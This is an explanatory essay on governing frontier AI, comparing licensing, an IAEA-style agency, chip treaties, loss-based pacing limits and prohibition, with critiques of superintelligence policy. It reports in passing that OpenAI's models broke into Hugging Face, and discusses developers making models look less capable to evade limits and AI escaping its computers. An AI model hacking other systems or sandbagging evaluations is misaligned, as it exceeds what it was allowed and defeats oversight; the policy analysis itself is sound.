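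Regulators would also need to understand the technology. In the United States, the first steamboat safety law came before there were enough independent experts to enforce it. Robert Fulton's boat went up the Hudson in 1807, and Congress passed the law in 1838, after a series of boiler explosions. It required inspections but didn't define a safe boiler. Local judges appointed the inspectors, and many of the people who understood steamboats had money invested in them. Congress wrote detailed standards in 1852 but left enforcement to local officials. In 1865 the overloaded *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed an estimated 1,700 people or more. Congress didn't create a national inspection service until 1871.

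AI regulators also struggle to find experts without a stake in the industry. One writer of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Expertise is also of limited use without legal authority. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced public testers of frontier models, yet *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory access to models among the gaps in British law, along with the lack of a power to stop dangerous development or use.

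In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argued that governments should build expert institutions before they attempt binding rules. Leicht pointed out that a law against future dangers imposes burdens immediately and delivers benefits later, if at all. Dramatic warnings can also backfire. Some decision-makers had come to expect AI-assisted pathogens sooner than the evidence justified, and advocates lost credibility when studies found that current models offered limited help.

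Some of this advice has proved sound. The safety institutes gave governments people who could investigate the incidents of 2026. Leicht also expected the opponents of California's vetoed bill to be stronger next time, but the state passed a narrower law less than a year later. Leicht wanted advocates to wait until the risks were more tangible, and conceded that the argument for waiting would be less persuasive if AI improved in sudden jumps without a big warning. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the risk of AI agents hacking other companies is tangible enough to meet that standard, but the risk of losing control of a superintelligence is not.

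Laws that expire offer some protection against a bad guess, because the rule lapses on a set date unless a new majority votes to keep it. But temporary laws can become permanent. In 1998 Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years, then repeatedly renewed the ban and made it permanent in 2016. It is worse when a safety rule lapses while it is still needed. An American law that protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it, and returned only in November. For AI, it would be safer to let detailed requirements such as a compute figure or a list of tests expire, and to make the duty to report and the power to inspect permanent.

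### Steps that suit every forecast

A few measures are worth taking now on any of the three paths for AI progress that Bengio and colleagues consider plausible. Large developers should have to report serious incidents and significant internal uses of their models. Governments should employ people who can examine those models, and give them the legal right to do so. Governments should also protect employees who report dangers, and strengthen the general defences that Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience. These measures will help against fraud and hacking by existing AI even if progress stalls, and there may be no time to create them if it accelerates.

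The case for other measures depends on when dangerous AI is expected. Licences for every frontier model, a cap on training or a large international inspectorate could be essential if it is two years away, but could do a lot of damage for little benefit if it is thirty years away or never comes. Governments can shorten the delay by preparing these measures now without adopting them. Officials can draft the licensing law, agree with other countries on definitions, decide what evidence would justify an emergency halt, and rehearse who would order it. This would take a small staff and would not require any company to stop work. In the illustration, at a yearly risk of 1%, each year saved would avoid roughly one percentage point of the danger, provided that the rules worked.

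## What new institutions have been proposed, and could they work?

Governments that want strong measures ready in advance can choose from several designs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions that build on one another. Each country would regulate its own frontier developers, an international agency would check that countries did this properly, a treaty would keep advanced chips from countries that refused, and the United States and its allies would train the largest models together. All four would reward participants with access to the chips needed for frontier training.

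Two of the models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Two other proposals, a limit on the growth of AI capability and an outright ban, differ even more from how Western governments treated the internet.

### Licences for frontier developers

Belfield proposes starting with lighter duties and building up to licensing. Companies would tell the government before they began a frontier training run, describe their security, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. As AI improved, they would also have to write a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear power station operators do. Later they might need a regulator's approval to start the run, as rocket companies do for a launch, and a second approval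 to release the model.

These duties would apply to training runs that use more than 10²⁶ operations. Belfield expected governments to raise that threshold over time so that it covered only a few companies, though falling training costs may require a lower one. Independent auditors and government safety institutes would test the models, and inspectors might visit data centres. If a company broke the rules, the government could halt its training run and stop it from assembling enough chips for another. This could hurt the company more than a fine, because a frontier developer that cannot train models soon falls behind.

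In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes monitoring frontier companies between approvals through "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organisations. Embedded evaluators could examine models that a company uses only internally, which inspectors who wait for a release never see.

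Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But supervisors can find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. The Fed later admitted that they had not made the bank act quickly enough. Evaluators whom a company lets in voluntarily have even less power, since they can't order it to do anything.

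In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that American law require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He adds that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's position on states and lawsuits is nearly the reverse of Section 230, which shielded online services from many lawsuits and overrode conflicting state laws.

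Licensing only works if a regulator can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and Weil doubts that anyone can do this for very capable AI. Belfield thinks a training run should go ahead only if regulators are confident that the risks are low enough. With present knowledge, a strict regulator might have to refuse every attempt at superintelligence, and a lenient one would approve runs without knowing whether they were safe. A company could also move its training to a country without licences, which is the usual argument for an international agency.

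### How nuclear inspectors work

Countries that join the NPT without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. The government declares how much uranium and plutonium the country has and where, and reports every delivery and shipment. Inspectors then compare the accounts with the material itself. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 80. It should end the year with 520. If inspectors find only 512, 8 kilograms are missing, and the agency assumes a country could make a bomb from that amount. Inspectors weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. They also leave seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

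The agency sets its goals for detecting theft according to how quickly someone could turn the stolen material into a weapon. It aims to detect the theft of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, spent reactor fuel within three months and low-enriched uranium within a year.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's accounts of nuclear material cover only what a government declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret bomb programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. In 1997 the agency added an agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take samples, but signing it is voluntary.

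The IAEA has few penalties of its own. Its board reports serious breaches to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium declarations. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### An international agency for AI

Belfield's International AI Agency would grow in stages. National safety institutes would first test models together, and countries would agree on safeguards at AI summits. The agency would then monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would help spread the benefits of the technology, which would give countries without frontier companies a reason to join. In OpenAI's 2023 version, the agency could restrict how widely a company deploys a model and set its level of security, but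 individual countries would decide matters such as what an AI may say.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private organisations do much of the research, and that the technology is changing fast and unpredictably.

Copying is the most serious of these problems. An inventory can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. Monthly inspections could catch a frontier training run, which takes months, but copying a finished model to another computer may take only hours. An agency could therefore inspect training fairly well but do little about a model after someone had stolen or published it.

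The location of the leading AI firms is a bigger obstacle to international inspection than their private ownership. International inspectors already visit privately owned nuclear plants, and Belfield thinks an AI agency could focus on five to ten firms. But the agency would have to begin with the United States and China, because most of the leading developers are there. The NPT does not require these two countries, or the other three nuclear powers it recognises, to accept inspections, though all five volunteer some civilian sites.

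A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union abolished their intermediate-range missiles. Each country stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. Those inspectors mostly had to recognise and count missiles, whereas AI inspectors might need to examine a company's most valuable secrets. Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, cited by Hatz, found that rivals need a lot of trust to help each other with complex technologies, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

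Nuclear institutions also had more time. Countries began signing the NPT 23 years after the first bomb, and Belfield accepts that building the AI institutions could take years or decades. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error in OpenAI models' text predictions has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Negotiations that last twenty years could easily produce rules for a kind of AI that is no longer being built.

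Hatz still finds the comparison useful because it can show when a successful nuclear policy would not suit AI, and because the history makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. These are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but they are not evidence that an AI agency would work.

### Chips and data centres as things to count

Chips are the nearest equivalent of plutonium because they are physical, scarce and hard to make. Belfield writes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each nuclear-related good under one set of export controls has 6 to 59. If trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses, so its site would be hard to hide.

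Under Belfield's scheme, every advanced chip would have a unique number in a registry. Owners would record each transfer, and auditors would make random visits to check that the chips were where they should be. Data centres would also report how customers use them. In one design, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not solve it in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only that the chip is in use, which protects trade secrets but leaves the purpose of the work uncertain.

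All of this becomes weaker as training a model takes less computation. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 100 days, if each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. The table shows how many of these chips could train an equally capable model in 100 days in later years, if better methods reduce the computation needed each year.

**Illustration only: chips needed to reach the same capability in 100 days**

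| Computation needed falls each year to | At the start | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 29,000 | 9,600 | 1,100 |
| A tenth | 29,000 | 2,900 | 29 |

A cluster of 29,000 chips uses tens of megawatts and needs a large building, while 29 chips fit into four servers. Inspectors could therefore keep most people from getting a given capability for a few years, but not permanently. They would have a better chance of tracking the leading companies, which will probably keep using every chip they can get. Counting chips is therefore more useful for slowing those companies than for stopping a capability from spreading.

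The case for all four institutions depends on the assumption that progress comes mainly from more compute. Belfield acknowledged that the case would be much weaker after large gains in algorithms, or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

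### A treaty that rations chips

In the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement offers a similar exchange. Countries could import advanced chips only if the international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Governments would build the registry and the audits first, and might later require chip features such as location tracking.

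Enforcement could be quicker than under the NPT. Exporting countries could stop chip deliveries without waiting for the Security Council, and a country that wants to stay near the frontier needs new chips every few years. But this works only while a few cooperative countries control the supply. China already designs and makes its own AI chips, and each restriction gives it more reason to improve them.

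Hatz's account of the Baruch Plan shows why rivals might refuse. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from everyone else. He thinks a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like.

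Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Those aims conflict if China sees the controls as the main threat, but they don't always have to, because neither government gains if terrorists get a model that can design a virus. An agreement limited to that danger would be closer to the original Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than a treaty that locks in which country leads in AI.

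Some strategists would rely on threats instead. Hatz describes one such proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by Hendrycks and colleagues. Each power would be able to sabotage its rivals' data centres, which would deter them from seeking dominance through superintelligence. This would need no treaty or inspectors, but each government would have to know how far its rivals had got, and could start a war by guessing wrong.

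### A joint project

Governments could also build the most powerful AI themselves. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would start with a pilot, receive more money if that went well and gradually absorb the other frontier projects. Talks with adversaries would come last. Training above the frontier threshold would take place only at the partnership's guarded sites, so its staff would both develop the AI and inspect it. The sanction against a company that stayed outside would again be denying it chips.

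Belfield expects such a project to be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state. He also thought rising costs would push companies to join, since frontier training would soon be too expensive for all but the richest companies. So far investors have been willing to pay. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 broke records, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Governments would therefore probably have to compel companies to join.

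International projects are rarely fast. The Manhattan Project produced a bomb in about three years, but one government ran it in wartime, with help from Britain and Canada. The seven partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect research to begin in 2034. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a more encouraging example, but it publishes its results and does no military work. A frontier AI project would have to keep its models secret, even from many of the citizens funding it.

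The project might not be able to keep its work secret. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and Ord, another researcher in Hatz's review, concludes that an AI project with equally strict security would still leak its main ideas. These leaks would keep rivals close behind, leaving the project little time for safety research. Members of a merged project would stop racing each other but would still be racing everyone else, and the merger would concentrate a great deal of power in one organisation.

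### A limit on the growth of capability

OpenAI's 2023 idea of a yearly limit on capability growth requires a scale for measuring capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no suitable scale exists. One more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature, but one more point on an AI test can mean a small improvement or a large one. A limit of, say, 20% a year would therefore have no clear meaning. The choice of measure also affects whether capability growth appears to be accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four metrics it compared.

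OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), has since argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing developers by a more precise measure, pretraining loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a 90% chance has a loss of 0.11.

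Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reach a loss between 0.70 and 0.68 on the company's test data, though he doesn't know which ones. He would want developers to have, for example, a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning before they go beyond an agreed limit. They would need to agree on that limit soon. According to Cotra and Denain, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one.

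The measure has technical problems. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If one company splits a word into two tokens and another splits it into three, the second company's loss per token is a third lower even when their predictions are equally good. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could solve this fairly easily with a shared test.

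They worry more that companies will cheat by making a model look less capable than it is. A company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z, which would make its measured loss infinite. Auditors would notice such a crude trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the company's training code and data.

Developers can also improve a model without reducing its loss. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were about the same. On a measure of capability, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough for further training of this kind to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on loss alone would not prevent recursive self-improvement.

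Anthropic has also warned, as Lorica notes, that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. When the limit ended or one company broke it, they would use all these methods at once and capability would jump. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit because they think the delay is worthwhile unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time does good. They want a neutral third party to enforce it, which Pachocki's proposal does not include.

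Anthropic has begun with a different kind of limit, promising on 30 November 2026 to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving its successors. The Straits Times noted that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and said the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

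The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he considers a case in which it takes six more generations of models to get from the start of recursive self-improvement to a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six of Amodei's longer waits would add 12 to 18 months. Even these figures overstate the delay, because the older models can continue the research during each wait.

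Whether slowing down helps depends on how developers use the time. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He says today's models are very informative, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But agreements between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledges that some would need government support. Until they have it, a company that breaks its promise to slow down faces little more than bad publicity.

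### Prohibition

Häggström compares the race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing to do is stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include Yoshua Bengio and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

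After the incidents of summer 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

A ban on superintelligence alone would be hard to apply, because people may not know that a model is superintelligent until they have built it. A 2024 plan by Miotti and colleagues would therefore also ban some steps towards it, such as AI that improves other AI and AI that can escape from the computers it runs on. Companies already use AI in much of their research, so banning AI that improves other AI would affect ordinary work today.

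Prohibition would be easier to inspect than licensing in one respect, because inspectors would need to find out only whether a forbidden training run was taking place, not whether it was safe. Past weapons treaties suggest that countries would have to let inspectors in. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

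Amodei considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but the company itself would make that judgment. In 2023 OpenAI objected on practical grounds that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year while more groups try to build it. A ban that at first required monitoring a few data centres might eventually require monitoring thousands of small ones.

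The conditions for lifting the ban are also vague. The Statement does not specify who would decide when scientists agree or how to measure public support. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published at the same time, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. But the poll covered only one country, so it does not establish global consent. In 2023 OpenAI also wanted people everywhere to decide democratically on the limits of AI, but admitted that it did not know how to design a process for this.

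A narrower ban might be easier to agree on. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) reviews a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who doubts that governments can ban AI techniques, since most also have harmless uses. Chesterman thinks the main thing missing is a ban on AI that people could not control or contain. That ban would permit a superintelligence if its developers could prove they controlled it, so inspectors would again have to judge safety.

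### Several overlapping bodies

Most of these plans need rival powers to agree, which they may never do. Chesterman writes that there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new institution when the UN discussed AI at its Summit of the Future in 2024. Maas's book describes an alternative in which many bodies with overlapping tasks each deal with part of the problem. One group of countries might agree on tests for frontier models, an engineering association might write security standards, and a UN panel might assess the evidence. These bodies could start immediately and learn from one another's mistakes.

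Overlapping bodies would be close to how the internet works, where an engineers' association sets protocols and a separate nonprofit manages names. Companies have a reason to follow internet standards, because a product that ignores them may not work with others. An AI model still works if its developer skips the safety tests, so these bodies would need some other way to make companies cooperate.

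One possible model is the Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that was not created by treaty. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks elsewhere then treat transactions with those countries as risky, which gives their governments a strong reason to tighten the controls. A group of countries with large markets could do the same for AI by telling banks, insurers and public buyers which developers had failed an audit. This could work against a company that needs foreign customers, but not against a secret government project.

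A patchwork of initiatives also leaves gaps. The UN estimated in 2024 that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and more than a hundred had joined none. Companies can move to places with looser rules. Chesterman adds that a few firms decide what to build and when to release it, while governments control markets and chips, and that neither group has a strong incentive to use its power for a common purpose.

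Chesterman thinks major new international institutions are usually created only after a crisis, as the United Nations was after the Second World War. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a partial exception, because countries agreed to it before the worst damage occurred. But unlike superintelligence, the ozone problem came from a small group of chemicals that industry could replace, and it caused damage that scientists could measure.

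| Proposal | Who has duties | What triggers them | Who checks | Response to a breach | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National licences | Frontier developers in one country | Planning a large training run or a release | Regulator, auditors, embedded evaluators | Halted training, loss of chips | Regulators can recognise a safe model |
| International agency | Member states and their largest developers | Passing a compute or capability threshold | National institutes, then international inspectors | Report to governments, loss of chips | The US and China admit inspectors |
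| Chip treaty | States that import advanced chips | Buying or moving chips | Registry and random audits | No further deliveries | Few suppliers, and training that still needs many chips |
| Joint project | Frontier developers in allied countries | Training at frontier scale | The project's own staff | Loss of chips for outsiders | Companies join, and secrets stay inside |
| Limit on growth | All frontier developers | Reaching an agreed level, or finishing a new model | Embedded evaluators and technical auditors | None yet beyond bad publicity | A measure that developers cannot evade |
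| Prohibition | Everyone | Building superintelligence or steps towards it | International inspectors | Forced shutdown, sanctions | Worldwide agreement, and development that inspectors can detect |
| Overlapping bodies | Whoever joins or needs access to members' markets | Varies with each body | Many separate organisations | Loss of customers, finance or reputation | Companies need those markets, and the gaps between bodies are small |

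## What are the costs and dangers of treating superintelligence as special?

Licences, inspections and bans would let officials stop people from building or publishing software that has not yet hurt anyone. Such powers have drawbacks even if superintelligence is as dangerous as their supporters fear, and if it isn't, they bring very little benefit. In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan disagreed in print about whether AI justifies these powers.

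### Thompson's case for extraordinary rules

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts much of the normal-technology view. When he wrote in May, economic growth was average, US unemployment was under 5%, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate. He also considers it normal for attackers and defenders to compete until they reach a new balance, as makers of locks and lockpicks did. But he asks what would follow if the view is wrong. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses", whereas an AI that builds better AI might quickly gain frightening abilities. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who puts the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60%.

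Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In their summary, Thompson argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can gain dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. An "abnormal" technology, in his words, "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

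Unexpected abilities are a good reason to test models before release, since a test may reveal what the developer failed to predict. They are a weaker reason for a lasting ban, because a government can't use them to work out which models to forbid.

### What makes a measure extraordinary

Thompson never specifies the rules he wants, so Kapoor and Narayanan offer their own definition of an extraordinary measure. They place government measures on a scale from ordinary to extraordinary and list three features of an extraordinary measure. It restricts people because of an anticipated harm rather than one that has already happened. It burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal might misuse. It also bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

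A measure may have only some of the three marks, and having all three does not rule it out. The more marks it has, the stronger the justification it needs. It also needs a stronger justification if a less restrictive alternative exists, such as spending on resilience. The table applies the marks to a mild measure and a severe one.

| Mark | Voluntary government tests before release | Compulsory licence for every capable model, with no open-weight releases |
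|---|---|---|
| Acts on anticipated harm | Yes, though the tests also produce evidence about whether the harm is real | Yes, since a model stays off the market even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous |
| Burdens people who did not cause the harm | Slightly, through staff time and perhaps a short delay | Heavily, since researchers and honest customers lose access because a few people might misuse it |
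| Bypasses normal lawmaking | Yes, if a president sets up the scheme by executive order | Only if a president imposes it without the legislature |

Kapoor and Narayanan put the voluntary tests low on their scale, although the plan then rumoured in Washington was an executive order. The number of marks is therefore a poor guide to how severe a measure is. A licensing law that Congress had debated for two years would have only two of the three marks, but it would restrict far more people than a mild executive order, which can have all three.

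Ordinary law also has some of these marks, and not only in the approval of new medicines. American pharmacies must keep certain cold medicines behind the counter, check buyers' identification and record their purchases, because criminals can turn one ingredient into methamphetamine. Hardly any of the buyers have done anything wrong, but few people would call the rule extraordinary.

The mark about responsibility also fits misuse much better than loss of control. If a terrorist plans an attack with a chatbot's help, the terrorist is mainly to blame. But when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no outside criminal took part, and OpenAI was in the best position to prevent it. A law that makes developers contain their own models therefore burdens the right people, and by Kapoor and Narayanan's standard, it needs less justification than a limit on what companies may release.

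### The case against nonproliferation

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly object to nonproliferation. Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, they write, but were at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to get. In their view AI has no such bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and a rival state can match the best models within months. They regard American export controls on chips as modest, but think they do little to keep dangerous abilities from the public. With open-weight models and paid access to commercial ones, ordinary users are at most a few months behind the frontier.

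Enforcement would therefore have to keep tightening. Suppose a government stops an American company from releasing a model that is very good at hacking, and some months later a foreign developer publishes the weights of an equally good one. The ban now achieves little unless the government also restricts open-weight models, and then it has to deal with foreign companies that sell access online. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this to end with officials licensing releases and controlling which research people can share. They ask supporters of such measures to say in advance where they would stop, including whether they would require approval for each new model or restrict researchers from moving between countries.

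History only partly supports this political prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan mention dynamite, which terrorists used so widely that Americans came to accept more surveillance by the FBI. But by 2000 the United States had dropped most of its encryption controls rather than tighten them until they worked. A government can also settle for a partial restriction and accept that it won't stop everyone.

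Their point about depending on one barrier is harder to answer. If a technical breakthrough made dangerous models cheap to train, nonproliferation could fail suddenly, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences ready.

Restricting AI to a few suppliers would also create single points of failure. In July 2024 one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. If the cost of a licence left only three approved providers of advanced AI, a flaw in one of their models could affect a large part of the economy at once. A thief would have fewer companies to break into, and a government that wanted to misuse AI would have fewer to pressure.

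Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments may choose nonproliferation anyway. Resilience needs new laws, public money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US federal government has found difficult for decades. Restricting AI companies may need only a president willing to use an existing law, such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Such a restriction is also morally satisfying, because most of the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

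### What a few months can buy

A barrier that lasts only a few months may still be worth having if defenders use the time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and say that testing models before release could help defenders prepare for new capabilities. Anthropic tried something similar in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a model with unusual hacking ability so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. According to its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, with added safeguards. Defenders had a head start of about two months. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient.

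How much a delay helps depends on how fast defenders work. If they repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, a three-month delay leaves 12.5% exposed when attackers get the model, compared with 73% if they repair a tenth each month. A browser maker can update most of its users within days, but many organisations are as slow to install patches as WannaCry's victims were.

Defences against biological threats usually take longer to develop than software fixes. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after scientists sequenced the virus, and that was exceptionally fast. Delay is most valuable where one organisation can make a fix that protects many people. It is much less valuable where every hospital, laboratory or water company has to act separately, unless governments help them during the delay.

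### Who gains from the claim?

The exemption OpenAI proposed in 2023 for systems below its threshold covered everything the company sold at the time. Whatever its leaders' reasons, the proposal would therefore have cost the company almost nothing in the short term.

Strict rules above the threshold might suit OpenAI too. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* asks whether audits and plans for containing dangerous models would form a "regulatory moat" of costs that only rich companies can pay.

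That criticism concerned a 13-page paper that OpenAI published on 6 April 2026. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" on the way to superintelligence. Its proposals, in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, included a public wealth fund, higher taxes on capital and benefits that follow workers from job to job. For safety, OpenAI suggested incident reports, legal limits on how governments use AI, and preparing for audits of "a narrow set of highly capable models" before and after deployment.

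*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) quotes criticism of OpenAI's paper from Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. Leicht wrote that such fundamental changes take heavy political work and would not happen just because a company had suggested them. On that reading, he said, the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". OpenAI would be discussing a grand settlement for the future while practical rules made no progress. Leicht wanted the industry to put its lobbying money and skill behind the policies instead.

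OpenAI's record gives this charge some support. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, compares OpenAI's paper with the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill included outside audits, incident reports, safety protocols and a public computing cluster, and OpenAI lobbied Newsom to veto it. Salvaggio allows that, on a sympathetic reading, the company objected to the details or to a state making the rules. Goldman also quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who liked the paper's ideas on auditing and incident reports but pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator behind New York's RAISE Act. The committee's biggest donor has been Greg Brockman, who co-signed OpenAI's 2023 post calling for special treatment of superintelligence.

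"Nihilism" is still too strong a word, because OpenAI later published a blueprint for a federal framework. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the blueprint includes evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits. The institute objects that these duties depend on earlier steps that the blueprint leaves out, but that makes the plan incomplete rather than empty. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, instead attacked the April paper for entangling business with government and welcoming "vast new government powers". A company could profit from both loose rules now and strict ones later, once it is large enough to afford to comply.

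James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, made a broader version of the charge in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* in December 2025. He thinks talk of superintelligence is mainly a strategy for gaining power. He argues that executives who warn of extinction make themselves seem indispensable, because only they appear to understand the danger. He also thinks the usual forecast of human-level AI in five to 20 years suits them, because it is near enough to justify huge investments now and distant enough to postpone accountability.

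O'Sullivan says that treating superintelligence as special hurts people whom existing AI already harms. His examples include warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm directs, and moderators who watch videos of abuse so that AI can learn to filter them. He notes that President Biden's 2023 order mentioned labour and discrimination but imposed its strictest requirements on developers of the largest models. Officials have limited time, so superintelligence will probably draw some attention away from existing harms. But governments can address both, and American states won their $17 billion settlement with Meta in the same summer that AI safety dominated the news.

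His remedies are also closer to special treatment than his criticism suggests. He says a democratic society could require developers to demonstrate safety before deployment, and could make international agreements to limit the most dangerous research. He objects to who makes the decisions and whose problems get priority.

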